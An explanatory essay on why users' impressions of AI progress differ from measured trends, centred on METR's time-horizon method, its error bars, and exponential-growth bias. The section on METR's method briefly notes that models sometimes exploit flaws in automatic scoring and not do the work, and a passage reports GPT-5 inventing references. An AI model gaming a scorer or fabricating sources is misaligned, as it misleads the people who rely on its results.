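# Why users' impressions of AI progress differ from measured capability trends

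## Two cases in which users and measurements disagreed

Researchers measure AI progress by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing the results. People who use the models every day also judge whether they are improving, and many publish their opinions. Between 2019 and 2025, the researchers' results rose steadily and fast. In the later part of that period, users' accounts swung from disappointment to astonishment, and in one well-known case the same person went from one to the other in about four months. Anyone who relies on these accounts to buy software or forecast the next few years has to work out why they differ from the measurements, and which source to trust on which questions.

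Felt progress here means a user's own sense, from using AI, of how much better it has become. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. In SWE-Bench Verified, for example, models have to fix real bugs in open-source software. The measured trend is the change over time in the best models' benchmark results. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools, such as opening files and running code, to finish a task with little or no human input along the way. To delegate is to hand a task to AI without doing it or closely supervising it, as when a programmer describes a feature, leaves, and comes back to a finished program. Accepting or rejecting each line that an autocomplete tool suggests is not delegating, because the programmer is still supervising closely.

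METR, a non-profit research institute that tests AI models, produces the measured trend cited most often in these disputes. The trend tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model's 50% time horizon is one hour, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on a programming job that takes a professional an hour, regardless of how long the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

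### The stall of 2025

Complaints that AI had stopped improving were common before 2025 began. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) described a widespread feeling that chatbots had barely improved since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, thought the feeling was wrong and that people had it because the recent gains were in graduate-level science questions and programming, where most people never see them. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

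That account fits casual chatbot users but not Dean Valentine, a founder of ZeroPath, a start-up that uses language models to find security holes in software. He needed models that were good at hard technical work, and he tested them. His post "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit" spread widely in the spring of 2025, and Romero quoted it at length on 9 April in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (2025). Valentine reported that other founders kept telling him that newly announced models had good benchmark scores but turned out mediocre on the founders' own work. ZeroPath saw the same in its private tests. Valentine wrote of the models' ability to take on new tasks, or a larger share of people's intellectual work, "I don't think they have improved much since August [2024]".

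He suggested as one explanation that the AI companies had trained their models on the test answers. Readers argued over this in the discussion under the post, *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, and several thought it unlikely. One pointed out that the search company Kagi keeps its own benchmark questions offline and still ranks the models in much the same order as the public benchmarks do. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company works hard to keep test data out of training, though some could have slipped in. He or she added that benchmarks had mostly stopped predicting usefulness because AI companies tune their models to do well on them. An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations there thought "narrow" a better word than "bullshit". He considered the evidence for large gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding overwhelming, and the evidence for gains on broad, fuzzy tasks weaker.

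When questioned, Valentine narrowed his claim somewhat, and he edited the post because its wording had exaggerated his difficulties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that ZeroPath used for most of its work, was better than the previous version, but by less than that version had improved on its own predecessor. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse than the older Claude. Valentine had therefore found slower progress on one difficult job. His report is stronger evidence than an impression because he based it partly on his own benchmark.

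METR's figures rise steeply over roughly the same period. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Some of that rise came before August 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose effect on ZeroPath's results Valentine had noticed immediately. His account and METR's figures therefore differ less than the title of his post suggests, though they still differ.

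The larger wave of disappointment came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up. Two days later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in the title of Marcus (2025), *GPT-5*. On 11 August The Conversation's *GPT-5 has AI just plateaued* (2025) raised the possibility that AI had plateaued. Newport, a writer and computer scientist, offered a technical explanation for why it might have in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He attributed the leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Companies had made both the model and the text larger, and when this brought diminishing returns, they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of work. Newport argued that post-training raised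 scores on specific benchmarks without the earlier leaps in practical ability. Marcus told him that he did not hear many companies describing the models of 2025 as a lot more useful than those of 2024.

More than 4,000 ChatGPT users also signed a petition asking OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn without warning. The petition reflects what those users liked, but it is poor evidence of what either model could do. Months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had reposted a remark by the writer Thane Ruthenis that a more appealing personality can easily make a model feel smarter than it is (Willison, 2025).

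METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the longest it had published, against about five minutes for GPT-4. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, the same months in which users were gloomy about AI progress, METR noted that AI's ability to work autonomously may have been advancing faster than its long-term trend. In *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, Lovely compared the gains between models. GPT-3 managed tasks of about nine seconds, so the time horizon grew about 33 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely read the smaller multiple as a relative slowdown, but GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, while GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4. The time horizon therefore doubled slightly faster in the second period, about every 6.1 months against 6.7.

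He mainly argued that reviewers had compared GPT-5 with the wrong thing. They set it beside rival models only weeks or months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over technology from before the chatbot industry existed. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its entry for the model, *GPT-5*, supports this. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on its release, with a score of 150. Three models released that June and July, one of them OpenAI's own, scored 147, 147 and 145. A user who already had one of those would have felt, correctly, that the improvement was very small.

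Many users were not using the model that METR had measured. "GPT-5" was a name for several models, and OpenAI's software chose among them. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, complained that users who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that this could change within a single conversation (reposted on 9 August in Willison 2025). In one independent ranking, GPT-5 came first at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

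### The jump of the following winter

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a widely followed AI teacher, gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said the models were surprisingly good compared with those of a year earlier, but he thought the industry was overselling them ("It's slop"). The post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him on his own habits: "For now, autocomplete is my sweet spot." He used agents only sometimes, for certain kinds of code. Willison (2025) pointed out on 18 October that Karpathy was also holding agents to a demanding standard. By "agent", Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern you would hire.

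On 26 February 2026 Karpathy published a very different judgment, which Willison (2026) reposted that day. Karpathy wrote that programming had changed abruptly in two months and that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He mentioned "a number of asterisks" but no longer doubted that agents could complete large, long tasks.

Others reached much the same view. Willison (2026) wrote on 4 January that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic looked like an inflection point, at which models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Paul Ford, a writer who once ran a software firm, wrote in the New York Times that Anthropic's coding agent had suddenly improved in November and had helped him with a data conversion for which he would once have charged $350,000. Max Woolf, a programmer sceptical of coding agents,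 spent weeks trying to make the new models fail at tasks that would have taken him months, and reported that they kept doing them correctly. He was frustrated that he could not call them ten times better than models a few months older without sounding like a promoter.

METR's time-horizon estimates did rise that winter, but they don't show a distinct change in December. In November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and described the result as on-trend. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's December estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Willison had in mind. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR re-estimated several models on a larger set of tasks, which changed the comparison between August and November.

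| Model | Release | First estimate | January 2026 estimate (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min (1.6 min to 6.9 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

On the first estimates, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was a doubling, and the step from OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 to GPT-5 was proportionally about half as large, which matches what users felt. The January estimates reverse the order, with GPT-5 improving on o3 by 77% and Opus 4.5 improving on GPT-5 by 50%. The intervals overlap so heavily that neither version deserves much weight. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that METR's estimates are good enough to follow the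 trend over years but too noisy to separate models a few months apart. They therefore can't refute Karpathy's claim about a particular December.

Over the longer run, the January figures show the time horizon of the best models doubling about every 89 days since the start of 2024, much faster than the seven months of the original trend. That period includes the whole supposed stall. The people who watched the measurements most closely were surprised too. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. By the next month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The day before Karpathy's post, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction to METR's latest results as having gone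 "from feverish to panicked".

Part of the perceived jump may have been a real change of pace. METR studied AI development at the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That is an average over a year, so it supports an acceleration around the time Karpathy noticed one but doesn't show that it happened in a single month.

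### Whose impressions these were

A practitioner here is someone who uses AI in their own serious work and judges it from that use. Valentine, Karpathy, Willison and Woolf all qualify. Marcus and Newport wrote about GPT-5 mainly as commentators, and Marcus's remark about companies relied on what practitioners had or had not told him.

Practitioners disagree among themselves. In the discussion of Valentine's post, one programmer had seen little improvement in his workflow since OpenAI's first reasoning model, while an employee of a market research firm estimated that AI could now automate about half of the firm's work for $50 per person per month. Readers of Newport's piece also disagreed. A specialist with a doctorate, whose employer allowed only older models, found ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in their field. Another reader, who paid for the newest reasoning models, reported large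 gains in productivity. But access to better models does not explain all of the disagreement. When the specialist tried GPT-5's reasoning version on a work problem, as suggested, it gave a confident but nonsensical answer and then invented references.

People also change their minds as the models change. In March 2026 a reader returned to Valentine's thread to ask whether he still saw things the same way. Someone using OpenAI's recent Codex models to look for software vulnerabilities began their reply with "Completely different."

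The dispute continued after both cases. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A day later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

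When a practitioner's impression contradicts a chart, the reader has to ask which is wrong, and about what. Valentine could be right about security testing while METR was right about self-contained software tasks, and the reviewers of GPT-5 could be right that it barely beat its rivals but wrong that progress had stopped. People's willingness to delegate may help settle the matter. Karpathy's reversal was largely a report of what he was now prepared to hand over, and someone who hands over work stands to lose if the model fails, unlike someone who only offers an opinion. But a modest gain in reliability may be enough to move a person from typing every line to handing over the whole job, so a sudden change in what people delegate need not reflect an equally sudden change in the models.

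## What a measured capability trend says

METR's time horizons can help show whether the models themselves improved suddenly or steadily, but only if the reader knows how METR estimates them and how large their errors are.

### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One very slow attempt affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average.) For tasks without reliable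 human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software scores the runs, and reviewers check any in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

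Suppose three programmers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The product of these times is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so this is a one-hour task. Suppose also that METR has ten tasks at each of five lengths and a model attempts each task six times, which makes 60 runs per length.

| Task length | Successful runs out of 60 | Success rate | Successes to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
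| 30 min | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 h | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 h | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 h | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of length halves the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures. A constant factor of this kind is what makes the curve logistic. Its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k is the steepness, or how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at 60 minutes and k at 1, the formula reproduces every row of the table. The model's 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Real results scatter around the curve, and METR looks for the values of h and k that fit them best.

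METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The trend up to November 2026

In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time of METR's original trend.

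The horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every 4.2 months on average. Had it doubled every 3.6 months throughout, it would have reached about 47 hours. Growth may therefore have sped up along the way, but the two endpoints are weak evidence for that because METR measured them with different tasks.

METR had to change the tasks because the models had become too capable for them. From May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month earlier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time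 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

An earlier change of tasks gives an idea of how much this can matter. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. If November's new tasks raised the reading by the same 55%, the comparable time horizon would be about 17 hours and the average doubling time 4.9 months. If they lowered it by the same factor, these would be about 42 hours and 3.7 months.

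The January change also affected the estimated growth rate. For models released since the start of 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. For the period since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The current estimate of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is a little slower than the fastest of these, but the tasks and dates differ, so this does not show a slowdown.

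The estimated growth rate is nevertheless more reliable than the estimated horizons. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known, though it often comes from a few attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's professionals were all twice as fast as typical ones, every task would be twice as long as METR thinks and every model's horizon would double, but the ratios between horizons, and so the growth rate, would stay the same.

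An error would not cancel in this way if METR happened to give the harder tasks to stronger people. METR would then underestimate the length of long tasks more than the length of short ones, and recent models would have improved faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

The trend has also been used for forecasting. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra chose 24 hours as her median guess in case growth had sped up, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Public models had passed both figures by November, though on the new tasks.

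### Why single estimates are rough

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR first estimated its 50% time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR calculates these intervals by resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. This interval was so wide largely because the model succeeded at most of the tasks, so METR had little data near the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 were rated at eight hours or more of human work, and only five of those ratings came from timing people, while the rest were estimates.

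The 80% time horizon of the same model was 1 hour 3 minutes, so its 50% horizon was about 14 times as long. For GPT-4 the ratio was about six. In the formula, k had fallen from about 0.8 to about 0.53, so success now declined more slowly as tasks got longer. This is an improvement in the model, but it makes the time horizon harder to measure, because on a flatter curve a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in length. If METR's success rates near the middle were five percentage points too high, it would overstate the horizon of the model in the made-up example by 22% and that of Opus 4.6 by 46%.

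Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds. This is probably a sign that the formula breaks down at the extremes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

There is some disagreement about which of the two published figures is the better guide, though METR describes their trends as very similar. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, noticed that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, two earlier OpenAI models, while the 50% horizon had people "going crazy". One reader passed on a friend's suspicion that noise had inflated the 50% estimate, and another replied that some METR staff thought the same of several recent models. If they are right, the 50% figure overstates the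 leap that many users reported that winter. Either way, the 80% figure is more useful to people who can't easily check the output or for whom a failure has serious consequences.

Another source of error is that METR drops failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task is harder than the successful times imply. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's figures may be too low on this point.

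The kind of task METR uses probably has the opposite effect. Most of its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified so that software can score them. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, rated most of their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or the need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict, although performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. METR later found that success rates also dropped substantially when people judged an agent's whole output instead of relying on an automatic test.

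The concern is greater because companies train their models on the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, so it works best where a check exists, as in programming and mathematics. For its November update, METR tried to avoid this problem by asking models to design new AI evaluations, the sort of open-ended work that AI researchers do. Its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at evaluation design, reaching what METR called "borderline above the bar", where models had been "clearly below" it a year before. But two or three verbal grades aren't enough to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

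### Whether "faster" depends on the axis

A more basic objection is that even perfectly accurate scores would not show how fast AI is improving. On this view, a higher score shows only that one model is better than another. A small gain in score might correspond to a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. When searching for a proof that software can verify, for example, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough, in which case going from 0% to 1% matters more than going from 50% to 99%. Without a natural unit, whether progress looks faster or slower depends as much on the chosen scale as on the models.

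Four imaginary models, released a year apart, make the point. The last column uses the formula above with k at 1.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Hours gained | Multiple of the previous horizon | Success rate on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 h | | | 25% |
| B | 3 h | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| C | 9 h | 6 | 3 | 75% |
| D | 27 h | 18 | 3 | 90% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in multiples, and slows at the end when measured by the success rate on three-hour tasks. All three measurements are correct. A user who gives models the same three-hour job every year sees only the change in success rate, and may sincerely report that the newest model was a smaller step than the one before.

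METR's defenders have a partial answer. An hour of skilled work means something outside the test because employers pay for it, and a model with a ten-hour horizon can attempt more expensive work than a model with a one-hour horizon. But equal multiples of human time are not necessarily equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, while METR's assumption held up fairly well elsewhere. Moving a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten.

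The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, at about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour in early 2025. This probably explains some of the very fast growth that METR measured from 2024. It does not explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, at least on the tasks that Fithian studied, which did not include the new tasks.

### Exponentials, S-curves and rising tides

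The dispute about where the trend is heading also depends on the choice of axis and curve. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off below a ceiling. A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) fitted an S-curve to AI progress, disputing the view that growth is exponential. Critics replied that later models had already exceeded the fitted curve.

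The reply is strong against that particular curve but weaker against S-curves in general, since anyone can refit with a higher ceiling and early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. A standard S-curve falls short of the exponential it resembles by a fraction equal to the current level divided by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a model at 27 hours would be 2.7% below the exponential, which is too little to detect with intervals as wide as METR's. The curve would not fall to half the exponential until it reached 500 hours. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves itself. It has seen no slowing, and without any, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

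A forecast that the midpoint has already passed is easier to prove wrong. It implies that the ceiling is less than twice the present level, and if the doubling time is 3.6 months, a few months are enough to show whether models exceed that ceiling.

A forecast of a slowdown is stronger when it rests on a mechanism than when it rests on the shape of a curve. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that much of the recent growth came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of their computing budgets, and that they could not keep multiplying it once it became a large share. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The post put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and METR's figure was almost the same in November 2026, so the slowdown has not shown up yet. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's inquiry at Anthropic also found no bottleneck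 or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Neither finding shows that the pace will last, but anyone who forecasts a levelling-off soon should now name a cause and a date.

Researchers at MIT examined more than 3,000 workplace tasks, a much broader range than METR's, and found broad, gradual gains, which they compared to a rising tide. Some of the conflict with a time horizon that grows tenfold in a year may be real, since many workplace tasks have no automatic check and companies can't train on them as easily. But much of it may come from measuring success rates instead of time horizons. If success rates fall as slowly with task length as they do for Opus 4.6, a time horizon ten times as long raises the success rate on a given task from 50% to 77%. Over a year, that is about two percentage points a month, which an observer tracking success rates across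 many occupations could fairly call gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Epoch used four measures: METR's time horizons, its own index of many benchmarks, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then fitted each curve to only the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. This guards against choosing a flexible curve just because it fits past data closely.

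Progress on three of the four measures had sped up since 2023. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

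Epoch's result, like any other, depends on the scales used. For time horizons it used a logarithmic scale, so steady doubling counts as steady progress and "acceleration" means that the doubling time got shorter. For the mathematics and WeirdML indices it used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This is better than averaging percentages, but the units are still a convention. Epoch scaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. The estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled since October 2025 has the same problem because it uses Epoch's general index.

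Still, the objection about units is weaker here. Rescaling a single measure can always remove a bend in its trend, but explaining away Epoch's finding would require rescaling three measures separately, each at about the point when reasoning models arrived. A real change in pace is the simpler explanation. It is less certain how general the change was, because the three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress on tasks without an automatic check may not have sped up as much.

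### What the trend supports about a particular job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observed that posts sharing METR's graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this inference. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job with an eight-hour day, because most jobs involve other people, accumulated context and goals that no program can score. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index. OpenAI has also reported weaker results on tasks that its staff assign than on METR's original tasks.

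The trend is more useful for a single task of the right kind, such as rewriting a company's reporting script with a clear specification and tests to confirm that the new version works. The company's own engineer might need an hour, but the time to compare with METR's chart is how long a capable newcomer would take, because METR's professionals come to each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took much longer than the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If a newcomer would need three hours for the script, the predicted success rate on METR's first curve for Opus 4.6 is about 70%.

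That is an average over many tasks, and this company has only one task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single trial is therefore very informative. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance of success before any trial is 50%. After one success, the chance that the next run succeeds is 83%, and after one failure it is 17%. An engineer who has tried today's model on this script knows more about whether it can do the job than anyone could learn from the chart.

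The engineer's result goes out of date, though, because a failure from a year ago came from a model with perhaps a tenth of the present time horizon. The chart's trend gives a rough idea of how long to wait for models to become more reliable at a kind of task. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.6, a kind of task that models complete half the time will be completed 80% of the time once the horizon has grown about fourteenfold, which takes roughly 14 months at the current pace. On the steeper curve of the made-up example, it would take about seven months. Both figures assume that the pace holds, that the curve keeps its shape, and that software can check whether the work is right.

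## How people misjudge exponential growth

A firm that plans 14 months ahead on METR's trend, which doubles about every seven months, has to picture a time horizon four times as long as today's. Most people picture something much shorter. Psychologists and economists call this tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor exponential-growth bias, and they have studied it since the 1970s with invented pollution figures, savings accounts and epidemics. Some people in the AI industry think it explains why the public doubts that AI is improving fast. It probably explains part of that doubt, but the bias only makes people underestimate growth, and users have reported sudden leaps as well as stalls.

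### The pollution index and the pond

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for successive years and asked them to estimate intuitively its value some years later. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives a typical series from this research: 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index would be about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir's (2022) summary, nine in ten of the 1975 participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

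Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people did multiply, but by too small a number. If the index grows by a factor of e^b each year, people behave as if it grew by αe^(βb), where b is the growth rate, β is the share of that rate they take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, b is 1, so a person with β at 0.2 and α at 1 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and expects the index to reach about 400. From a graph, the same person would expect about 180.

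The participants differed a good deal in α and hardly at all in β, so those who came closest to the right answer were no better at seeing the growth, only more willing to give large numbers. Someone with α at 1.5 would expect the index to reach about 3,000, which looks much better than 400 but is still only a seventh of the correct value. Similarly, a person who correctly predicted enormous AI progress may have read the trend well or may simply tend to give large numbers, and one good forecast isn't enough to tell which.

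Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the founding study seriously flawed and warns that researchers still cite it in growing numbers. The study's exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. The direction of the error is better supported, because later researchers found errors in the same direction with other people, on other tasks and with money at stake.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Han Timmers tested 128 psychology students at Leiden and found that showing them more data points did not improve their estimates. All the students saw a series that covered the same range, but some saw three numbers, some five and some seven. They had 20 seconds for each problem. A rival theory held that people fit the simplest smooth curve, a polynomial, through the points they see, which predicts higher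 estimates when there are more points. The table gives the results for a series that rises from 3 to 148. The typical answers come from lines the experimenters fitted to the students' responses.

| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Answer if people fitted a polynomial | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | about 780 | 737 | about 8,100 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | about 440 | 2,625 | about 8,100 |
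| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | about 320 | 4,035 | about 8,100 |

Seeing more data made the students' answers worse. Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the points get closer together. Students who saw only three numbers did not perceive the rate of growth any better, but the large gaps made them feel that the answer would be big.

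In three experiments published in 1979, the same two researchers presented growth without numbers, as duckweed spreading over a pond. People underestimated this growth too, and again did worse when they saw more stages of it. If duckweed doubles its area every day and covers the pond on day 30, it covers about 3% on day 25, so an observer that day has little reason to worry unless they think in doublings.

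New AI models arrive every few weeks, and each is usually a small step beyond the last, as GPT-5 was. Someone who tries every release sees something like the seven-number series, while someone who checks once a year sees something like the three-number series. If the Leiden result carries over, the person who tries every release will have the poorer sense of overall growth. But the result comes from a classroom exercise with 20-second problems, so applying it to AI users is a large extrapolation, and nobody seems to have tested it on them.

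Presenting growth as a falling series helped people more than showing them more of the growth. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht series that fell by a constant factor, as land per person does when a population grows. The best quarter of the students now answered correctly, and the middle student took account of more than half of the growth rate instead of a fifth. Students who were asked when the series would reach a given level did better still than those asked how low it would be in a given year. Falling series are probably easier to judge because they drop most of the way early, where people can see it, and can't go below zero. The time horizon can also be presented this way. A 32-hour project needs 32 separate hand-offs to a model with a one-hour horizon, and each doubling of the horizon halves that number until only one is needed.

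### A formula for the error

Economists took up the subject because compound interest is exponential growth. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, showed that households with more of the bias borrow more and save less. In their model, a person who invests a sum PV at interest rate i for t periods expects to end up with

PV(1+i)^((1−θ)t)

where θ measures the bias. At θ = 0 the person is right. At θ = 1 he or she expects no growth at all. In between, the person in effect counts only some of the periods.

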